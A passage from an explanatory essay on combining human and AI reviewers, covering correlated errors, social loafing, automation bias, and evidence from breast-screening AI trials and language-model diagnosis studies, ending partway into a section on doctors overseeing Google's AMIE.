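These rules are harder to apply to promotion, because Imran's employer has exactly twelve posts. The employer can use the either rule to draw up a shortlist, where including a weak candidate wastes only an hour of somebody's time. It can't use the rule for the final choice, because two managers with different lists of twelve would together name more than twelve people.

### When reviewers miss the same people

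Everything so far assumes that the reviewers err independently, and real reviewers don't. Let *P* be the probability that both miss the same ill person. If their misses are unrelated, *P* is *m*². If the second reviewer misses exactly the people that the first one misses, *P* is *m*. The correlation *r* measures how far a real pair lies along the way from one to the other:

*P* = *m*² + *r*(*m* − *m*²) = *m*² + *r*·*m*(1 − *m*)

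With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, *P* is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The either rule then finds 88 per cent of the ill rather than 96 per cent, or about 53 people. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* describes how vets make the same correction when they combine a blood test with a faecal test for paratuberculosis in sheep, though they write the extra term as a covariance.

A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as a second reviewer who copies the first one's answer for a random half of the patients and judges the rest independently. Under the either rule, the second reviewer's contribution is the share of patients whom the first one misses and the second one finds. This share is *m* − *P*, which simplifies to *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the contribution, and a correlation of 1 removes it, however skilled the reviewer is.

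False alarms follow the same formula with *a* in place of *m*. The table below compares independent reviewers with reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both ill and healthy people. The arbitration figures assume that all three reviewers give the same answer on half of the cases and judge the rest independently.

| Rule | Independent: found, false alarms | *r* = 0.5: found, false alarms |
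|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 48, 497 | 48, 497 |
| Either of two | 58, 969 | 53, 733 |
| Both of two | 38, 25 | 43, 261 |
| Third decides disagreements | 54, 72 | 51, 285 |

When reviewers tend to make the same errors, every rule for combining their decisions performs more like a single reviewer. The rule that both must agree loses the most of its intended benefit, because its false alarms rise tenfold. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match in remote identification. If both work from the same blurred photograph, their agreement may protect an innocent person much less than two independent confirmations would.

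Fanshawe and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume that tests are independent, using data from Oxford, where 1,309 patients with symptoms took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of ten cancers. Repeating it and acting on a positive result from either test found no additional cancer and produced 48 more false alarms. If the tests had been independent, sensitivity should have risen from 90 to 99 per cent. Among the patients with cancer, the correlation between the two results was 0.667. Ten cancers are far too few to measure it well, but a high correlation is plausible because a tumour that doesn't bleed one week may well not bleed the next.

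In the plan for Ruth's hospital, the first reader misses 40 per cent of the cancers and the second finds half of those, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.17. If it were 0.5, the second reader would find two or three of the eight remaining cancers instead of four, and each cancer found would take about 65 hours of reading instead of 39. Many hospitals would still accept that, but the case for a second reader would be weaker.

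In the south of the Netherlands, adding a blinded second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and recalls for further tests from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. For every 10,000 women screened, that is eight more cancers found and about 52 more false alarms. This trade-off is much better than in the invented example because these readers flag far fewer healthy women.

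### Why they make the same mistakes

Reviewers' errors are correlated partly because some cases are hard for everybody. Many competent readers will miss a faint tumour in dense tissue, for example. An operator can't do much about that, but other causes of correlation come from how it organises the review.

One cause of correlated errors is shared data. Every manager who reviews Imran's file sees the same twelve months, so errors caused by that data have a correlation of 1 across managers. For those errors, the next manager's contribution under the formula is zero.

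Missing information may be especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In each of the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because pooling every system's objections amounts to using the either rule. The reviewers were also machines, but a person reading Imran's file has the same difficulty, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

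Shared training is another cause. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans and 5.1 per cent for an AI and a human. Overlapping comments are not quite the same as overlapping errors, because two reviewers can both be right about different things. Still, the result suggests that checking an AI model with a similar model adds less than checking it with a person, and that an AI and a person can make a good pair.

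A reviewer and an AI make a good pair only if the reviewer thinks independently, and showing every reviewer the same AI output prevents that. In the *Radiology* experiment described earlier, readers first saw ten correct AI suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then forty more, of which twelve were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

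If two of those inexperienced readers see the same wrong suggestion, both will be wrong about 64 per cent of the time (0.802²), even if their judgements are otherwise independent. For two very experienced readers, the figure is about 30 per cent. The "AI" in this experiment was simulated and gave wrong suggestions far more often than a hospital should tolerate, so these figures don't apply directly to practice.

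Experience sometimes protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who assessed brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that seniority is enough to prevent automation bias.

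Rank and incentives can also lead reviewers to make the same errors. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where second readers start without seeing the first reader's opinion but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. A junior manager reviewing a promotion after the head of department has the same reason to agree. Two managers whose bonuses depend on the number of claims closed will both tend to favour fast workers, even if neither sees the other's notes.

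### Effort when others share the task

The formulas also assume that a reviewer works as hard in a pair as alone. People tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. Dietlind Helene Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has spent several years testing whether people also put in less effort when they share the job of checking for errors.

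In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants had to order supplies, exchange coolant and monitor an automated system that made 144 decisions. They could check each decision by opening the raw data. Half were solely responsible for checking, while the others believed they shared the responsibility with the person at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count.

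People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, and people who thought they had a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. Pairs covered 125, counting a decision as checked if either partner had checked it. Two people who each worked as hard as the solo participants, and chose their checks independently, would have covered about 137. The actual gain over one person alone was about half the expected gain, and was too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance.

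In Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring individually found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. Another group, who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance, monitored about as carefully as the solo participants, and their teams did find more failures. An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, likewise found that people loafed less when they expected someone to track their individual results.

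In these plants two people watched at the same time, while reviewers of scans or promotions usually work one after the other. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, summarises two experiments conducted with Manzey on sequential checks, again with other tasks competing for attention. When the second person could not see the first one's results, neither loafed. When the second person could see them and the first was highly reliable, the second checked much less than people working alone. Teams still caught more defects than individuals in both designs.

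Cymek then removed the competing tasks and made the work more like reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 grainy images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E. Participants moved a small window over each blurred image to sharpen the part beneath it, which let Cymek record where and how long they looked.

Sixty participants took part in the blinded version. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and teams of two found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 65 per cent that two independent solo searchers would find. False alarms over the whole session rose from 1.6 per person to 3.0 per team. There was no sign of loafing in either position. The averages imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between the two partners' misses, but letters scattered at random in noise probably vary much less in difficulty than real tumours do.

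In the unblinded version, with 57 participants, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be always right for the first three-quarters of the session and then stop, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors put in less effort than first inspectors, spending 7.0 seconds on each image compared with 8.9, but their time did not differ significantly from the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. After the marks stopped, people working alone found 36 per cent of the targets and teams found 67 per cent.

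Cymek assembled these teams afterwards from people who had not actually worked in sequence, so the team figure is weak evidence of how a second inspector would react to a real partner's mistakes. The results still favor checking one after the other, which kept most of the benefit of a second person, whereas simultaneous monitoring could lose all of it.

Cymek suggests that workload explains part of the difference between the sequential experiments, because people with other tasks can save effort on the shared one. That would make reduced effort more likely in promotion reviews than in screening. Screening readers spend a stretch of time only reading scans, but the managers who review Imran's file also have teams to run, so they are more like the people in the chemical plant experiment than those searching for letters.

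Reviewers are more tempted to slack off when the first check is reliable. Cymek describes an older study in which people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, whereas people who followed a careless colleague did not. Reviewers who check the work of an accurate AI system are in the same position as those who followed the reliable colleague. Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* reports on another experiment by Cymek's group, in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components, some of them after a robot had supposedly done so first. The volunteers treated the robot much as people treat human partners.

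Loafing and correlated misses can together make two reviewers find fewer patients than one. In the invented disease example, each reviewer's sensitivity would drop from 80 to 60 per cent if each found a quarter fewer patients because the other was there. If they erred independently, the either rule would still find 84 per cent of the ill, or about 50 people, slightly more than the 48 found by one reviewer who knew that nobody else would look. If their misses also had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would find 72 per cent, or about 43 people.

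Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, which assumes that each additional person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The experiments included at most two people, so how much a third reviewer loafs is unknown.

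### Sceptical readers in Strasbourg

Second readers in Strasbourg went along with a wrong colleague more readily than with a wrong AI, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system acted as first readers and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 women's mammograms with the boxes visible. They could accept, dismiss or add to the boxes, and their decision was final.

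The researchers randomised whether the boxes came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader was told which. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Telling second readers whether the AI or a radiologist had gone first raised their correction rate from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. The paper describes this rate as a share of the first reader's errors, but it appears to be a share of all readings in which the AI went first, because the published test statistic fits 60 and 84 corrections in two groups of 440 readings.

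Despite this scrutiny, the final results were worse when the AI went first. The abstract obscures how that happened, because it gives the final results of the AI-first readings as if they were the AI's own. The body of the paper has both:

| First reader | Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI | After the second reader | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
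| Radiologist | Alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | After the second reader | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Second readers improved accuracy by nearly seven points when the AI read first and by half a point when a radiologist did. They had more to correct after the AI because it produced many more false alarms. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and a stricter threshold might have changed the result.

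The sensitivity column is more worrying. A second reading raised the share of cancers found by more than six percentage points when the first reader was a radiologist, but by less than two when it was the AI. Second readers dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked thirteen times, but never one that a radiologist had correctly marked. They seem to have discounted the AI's flags in general, which led them to reject many false alarms but also a few real cancers.

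They were also much better at spotting some false alarms than others. They rejected 63 per cent of the AI's boxes around large harmless calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those around harmless masses, which presumably look suspicious to people too.

For someone like Ruth, whose cancer the AI missed, the most useful figures are in the table of paired outcomes. First readers of both kinds missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them, or 38 per cent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the invented example, among readers who could all see the first reader's marks. (The same table has more false alarms by first readers than their separately reported specificity allows, but its cancer counts roughly agree with the rest of the paper.)

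The study covered one hospital, with an artificially high share of cancers and no older images for comparison. If the results are reweighted to the 0.6 per cent prevalence in the invented example, the readers would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women when the AI gave the first opinion and 168 when a radiologist did, several times the rate in English screening. The comparison between AI and human first opinions is more reliable than these absolute figures, because the same readers saw both kinds at random. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

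Differences in preparation are a likely reason that these radiologists resisted the AI and those in the *Radiology* experiment followed it. The Strasbourg readers received a summary of the system's accuracy and common failures beforehand, while the others had just seen it be right ten times in a row. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. Results from outside medicine fall between the two. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who never responded to a claim, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted others. Reviewers and the AI together generally did better than either alone.

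### What to show reviewers, and when

A reviewer can judge the case before or after seeing the AI's output. Judging first keeps the reviewer's errors separate from the AI's and leaves a record of the initial judgment, so the operator can later see when the AI changed it and whether it should have. The AI can still influence the reviewer afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed to something they had overlooked, which is what a hospital wants. Others trusted the AI more than themselves, and this was the main reason when trainees changed only their confidence.

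Keeping the human and AI readings independent takes time. If the AI in the invented example is as accurate as a reviewer and errs independently, the two will disagree on about 960 of the 10,000 scans. At a minute each, a second look at those adds 16 hours to the 167 hours for the first reading. The hospital also can't use the AI to show the first reader where to look or to decide which scans need less attention. Promotion decisions need very little extra time. Imran's manager can write half a page about each of the forty applicants before opening the ranking, and then needs to return only to those where the manager's assessment and the ranking differ.

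Whether to blind the second reviewer to the first reviewer's decision is a separate choice. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of it, covering 1.12 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared her, seeing the decision made no difference.

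All the English centres sent disagreements to arbitration, so when a second reader copied the first reader's decision to recall, a doubtful case never reached the arbitrator. The final recall rate was 3.96 per cent with blinding and 4.16 per cent without it, a difference of 20 per 10,000 women, and sensitivity was practically the same. Blinding may not account for all of this small benefit, because first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that blinded the second reader, and they made their decisions before the second reader did.

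Cooper and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch programme that in effect used the either rule, recalling every woman on whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was 83 per cent with blinded reading and 76 per cent with unblinded reading, and blinded reading led to more recalls. This makes sense, because an unblinded reader who goes along with a colleague removes a disagreement. The programme then loses a recall that might have found a cancer, whereas a programme that uses arbitration may lose the chance to stop a needless recall.

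An operator that uses the either rule should therefore insist on blinding, and one that arbitrates should still prefer it, because it adds little work. In the English data, readers disagreed on 3.57 per cent of women when blinded and 3.37 per cent when not, so blinding sends the arbitrator about 20 more cases per 10,000. Blinding does remove an opportunity to learn. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see a senior colleague's opinion, which is reasonable as long as the hospital counts those readings as training rather than as independent checks.

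It also means the operator can't send the second reviewer only flagged cases, but would have to mix in enough cleared ones that the reviewer can't guess which are which. Under the both rule, adding one cleared scan for every flagged one would double the second reviewer's work from 545 scans to 1,090, which is still far fewer than 10,000.

Finally, the operator can record each reviewer's performance and share it with them. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, expecting this feedback was enough to restore the benefit of a second person. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that the Dutch screening programme planned to introduce such feedback when it switched to digital images, by automatically storing both readers' scores and monitoring each radiologist.

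Measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes a long time when the disease is rare. Mammogram readers in England must read at least 5,000 scans a year, which would include 30 cancers at the prevalence in the invented example. After two years, a reader who has found 48 of 60 cancers could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent, so a hospital's ranking of readers by one year's misses would mostly reflect chance. Reviewers who fear blame for a miss may also flag more people. In Cymek's unblinded experiment, first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks. They raised more than twice as many false alarms as people working alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

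Promotion decisions have no later diagnosis to score a manager against, but the employer can still record whether each manager opened the leave and payroll records before signing, how long they spent on each applicant, and how often they departed from the ranking. Managers who know about these measures can satisfy them without thinking, by leaving a file open over lunch or moving one applicant up a place. So the employer should also read a sample of their written reasons, which might take ten minutes a file.

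## Reviewing an AI-supported medical diagnosis

The best evidence on layered review in medicine comes from breast screening, because European programmes used two readers long before they had AI. Several large studies have tested AI at different points in that process. Researchers know much less about language models, which give a doctor a written diagnosis instead of a marked image.

### A mammogram's route through double reading

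In British breast screening, two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. The readers are radiologists or specially trained radiographers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. If both readers clear the woman, her next invitation comes three years later. If they disagree, her mammogram goes to arbitration. If both want to recall her, some centres recall her at once and others still send the case to arbitration.

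The choice of which cases to arbitrate seems to change how people read. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examined two London centres. One arbitrated only disagreements, 3.9 per cent of women. The other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, 11.3 per cent. Readers at the second centre flagged more healthy women, perhaps because they knew that a panel would look again. After arbitration, the two centres' results were almost identical.

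Programmes also differ in who arbitrates. In southern Sweden, two radiologists meet to discuss the difficult cases. In Denmark, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced screening radiologist decides after seeing both earlier opinions. That radiologist may already have been the second reader of the same mammogram, in which case only two people have reviewed it and one person's opinion counts twice.

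### Replacing the second reader

Warren and colleagues tested replacing the second reader with AI. They selected 50,000 women, 25,000 from each centre, and analysed 45,602. Most of the others were excluded because Google's AI system can't process breast implants or anything except the four standard images. Two readers had judged each mammogram at the time, mostly in 2016. The human arm used both of their opinions, while the AI arm used the AI's opinion in place of the second reader's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the resulting 8,732 cases without knowing how they had turned out.

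The researchers knew that 723 of the women received a cancer diagnosis in the 39 months after the mammogram. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, 136 came to light between screening rounds (interval cancers), and 235 were found at the next round. In the table, a flag from either reader counts as a positive result before arbitration.

| | Human arm, before → after arbitration | AI arm, before → after arbitration |
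|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| Found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Found at the next round | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

The overall sensitivities look low because they include cancers that screening did not find at the time. After arbitration, the AI arm's sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher than the human arm's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 3.2 points higher. Replacing the second reader with this system is therefore unlikely to cause many more cancers to be missed. The replacement did not lead to earlier detection either, even though the AI arm had flagged about a third of the cancers found later before the panels reviewed the cases.

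Human readings fell by 50 per cent, from 91,204 to 45,602, while arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Women whose images the AI can't process would still need two readers, so the overall reduction in readings would be 46 per cent. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the paper estimates that total reading time would fall by 40 per cent, but its counts give a fall of about a third. A hospital that is shortest of senior arbitrators might gain very little.

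### The 93 overruled cancers

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, but most of these decisions were not clear-cut mistakes.

Screening had originally found only 13 of the 93 cancers. These 13 look most like reviewer error, though the panels made similar errors without AI. In the human arm, they dismissed about 26 of the 352 cancers that the original process had caught. The other 80 of the 93 were found later, 28 between screening rounds and 52 at the next round. Some of these may have been barely visible or invisible on the mammogram.

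The AI had also often flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. Independent experts had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had marked somewhere else. If the panel had agreed to recall these women, doctors would have started by examining healthy tissue and might have sent them home. In 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer along with harmless spots. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, of which the AI had found one.

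The panels had good reason to be sceptical of the AI. Among the cases that went to arbitration, it recommended recalling 3,124 healthy women. The panels rightly overruled it on 2,307 of them, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. They saw the boxes the AI drew but not the confidence score for each one. They also had earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't use, for three-quarters of the 93 women whose cancers they dismissed. If a suspicious spot looks the same as it did three years ago, a reader will usually dismiss it, and that is usually the correct decision.

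The 24 cleanly marked cancers are the strongest reason to improve the display. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each mark, and letting the AI compare earlier images. Readers also need to learn how their overruled cases turned out, because otherwise a panel that is right in 25 of 26 cases cannot find out what the one it got wrong looked like.

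None of this would help Ruth, because the AI clears her mammogram.

### Adding a further read

A hospital can keep both human readers and use the AI to send some cleared cases back for another review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports how the Scottish project GEMINI did this in live screening in Aberdeen in 2023. The readers worked as usual, without seeing the AI's output. Whenever the AI flagged a woman they had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed her case.

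Among 10,889 women, double reading found 106 cancers. The AI sent back another 1,345 cases to the senior readers, who recalled 55 of those women. Eleven of the 55 had cancer, and four of those 11 had already been through arbitration. The extra step increased recalls by 11.3 per cent and human readings by about 6 per cent.

The panel settled 63 per cent of these extra reviews within thirty seconds, including three of the 11 cancers. When it dismissed a case, over half the time it was because the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier ones. Ruth's readers can't make that comparison while her old images are at another hospital. A distortion that is new since her last mammogram would be far more alarming than one that has been there for years.

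GEMINI also shows how easily a layer of review can fail to run. Because a coding error ended staff sessions after thirty minutes of inactivity, the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. The AI couldn't process the images of another 1,260. Fewer than two-thirds of the 17,421 women who attended got the extra check. The others still had two human readers, but in a hospital that had replaced a reader with the AI, the same fault would have left them with only one.

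*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar arrangement in Germany, with a different AI system and 15,356 women. Any mammogram that either of two radiologists or the AI found suspicious went to a consensus meeting of two readers and a programme director. The radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI found ten more, an increase of 9.5 per cent. With the AI, the meetings considered 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and recalls rose from 689 to 838.

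The German programme recalled about 15 more women for each extra cancer it found, and the Scottish programme recalled five more. The Scottish panel recalled 4 per cent of the cases that the AI sent back, compared with about 17 per cent in Germany. Different thresholds and patients could explain some of this gap. Even so, the number of needless recalls depends heavily on how the panel treats the AI's flags, so a hospital can't work it out from the AI's accuracy alone.

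The AI and the radiologists also found different cancers. Of the ten that only the AI found, nine were invasive and of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative cancers, which are often aggressive. These numbers are small, but they support using the AI alongside radiologists rather than replacing them. Neither study has yet reported interval cancers, so nobody knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

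### Letting the AI decide how many people read

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI. The AI gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2 per cent of the total. Radiologists were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

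*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start. They could see the AI's marks, available for scores of 8 and above, only after reading the images without them. Second readers could see the first reader's opinion, as is normal in that region. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

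Readers were deliberately shown the score first. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "beneficial bias", meant to make readers more relaxed about low-risk images, where most suspicions are false alarms, and more careful with high-risk ones. Readers did not always follow the instruction for the extra-high-risk group, and recalled only 38.9 per cent of those women.

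Radiologists found 338 cancers with this arrangement and 262 with ordinary double reading, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 and 765. Radiologists did 44.2 per cent fewer readings with this arrangement, and consensus meetings hardly increased.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it spares women something worse later, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers over the following two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent. The researchers had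 decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20 per cent, and the result just meets that standard. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives the absolute range as about seven fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to three more.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 per cent without AI to 80.5 per cent with it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the next two years (about 82 with AI and 93 without), a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the additional cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may well help. Some might never have caused any harm, and detecting those would be overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

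MASAI also changed several things at once, so it can't show that one reader is as good as two for a low-risk mammogram. The scores and marks may have improved the reading enough to hide a loss from dropping the second reader. In earlier studies, the same AI version placed 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening in the top risk group. Most women with the remaining cancers, including Ruth, would get one reader, who would know that the AI had rated the image as lower risk.

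| What the AI does | Study | Cancers found, with AI and without | Recalls, with AI and without | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader | Warren and colleagues | 49.2% and 48.0% of all cancers within 39 months | 3.9% and 4.2% of women | Readings down 50%, arbitrations up 53% |
| Sends cleared cases back | de Vries and colleagues | 117 and 106 | Up 11.3% | Readings up 6% |
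| Acts as a third reader | Lehnen and colleagues | 115 and 105 | 838 and 689 | Consensus cases up 61% |
| Sets the number of readers | Hernström and colleagues | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women | 2.1% and 1.9% of women | Readings down 44% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different AI systems, thresholds and populations. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials and found that screening with AI detected 13 per cent more cancers, with a range from 17 per cent fewer to 55 per cent more. It advises against using that figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

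### Where an hour of reading finds most

A hospital choosing among these arrangements has a limited number of reading hours. In the invented screening programme described earlier, a second reader checked the mammograms that the AI had cleared and found four more cancers, spending 39 hours of reading per cancer found. Real data now suggest that this estimate was optimistic.

Oberije and colleagues simulated dropping the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both cleared a woman. Using 306,839 past mammograms from three English centres, they estimated that this would cut the workload by 39.6 per cent and miss 0.11 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one in 9,000. At a minute per image, the second reader spends roughly 120 hours to find each of those cancers.

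The extra reviews in GEMINI were far more productive. The 1,345 reviews took a total of about 12 hours, estimated from the midpoint of each recorded time band. With two or three people in the room, that is two or three hours of staff time for each of the 11 cancers, excluding the tests for the 55 women recalled.

A hospital that can't do both should therefore move some of its second readers' time from images that the AI and a person have both cleared to images on which they disagree. De Vries and colleagues also simulated this combination. It would have found 10.4 per cent more cancers than double reading, with about the same number of recalls. The number of human readings would have fallen by 31 per cent if one person handled each extra review, or by 19 per cent if three did.

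Employees of the AI's maker helped write both papers. A simulation also assumes that the first reader stays just as careful when nobody else will review the case. The women who are worse off under this plan are those in Ruth's position.

### When the AI offers an argument

A radiologist can look at the spot that an AI has marked, but a doctor reviewing a language model's diagnosis has to assess a written argument. A well-written wrong answer may look no different from a right one, so the doctor has to check whether the facts in it are in the patient's record, whether it leaves anything out, and whether the conclusion follows.

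The early trials gave doctors GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in one of these trials, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In the first, from 2025, doctors using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the second, from 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that a doctor with AI reliably outperforms the AI alone.

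Some doctors evidently reject good advice on written cases, but this is not enough reason to remove the reviewer. In a written case, someone has already selected the relevant facts and checked that they are true. In a clinic, the patient may have forgotten to mention a drug, or the record may belong to someone else, and the reviewer is there partly to notice that. The trials do support measuring overrides in both directions, by counting the right answers that reviewers reject as well as the wrong ones they catch.

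Faulty AI advice harms reviewers' judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made those decisions worse than they were with no support. Training is only a partial defence, since *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

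Asking the model to explain its diagnosis doesn't reliably help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed a case, then diagnosed it again after seeing a model's output, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the output was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning made no difference. These estimates are extremely imprecise. The physicians also rated the biased outputs lower, so they seem to have sensed a problem but been unable to correct it.

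The risk looks smaller when the AI is rarely wrong and nobody has planted the errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologist adopted the error to the patient's detriment despite being able to see the tissue.

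*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5 per cent of its responses. One response described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. The cardiologists usually caught such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE than without it. But the 6.5 per cent figure comes from their own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed. When they questioned AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself, which suggests that an easy habit for reviewers would be to ask the AI where in the record each important fact comes from.

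### Doctors who approve AMIE's work

Google has also tested having AMIE talk to the patient and a doctor approve the result later. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), AMIE interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give any individual diagnosis or advice. A separate AI agent checked each message and removed anything that broke this rule. AMIE then wrote a note covering the patient's account, the observable findings, its assessment and its plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

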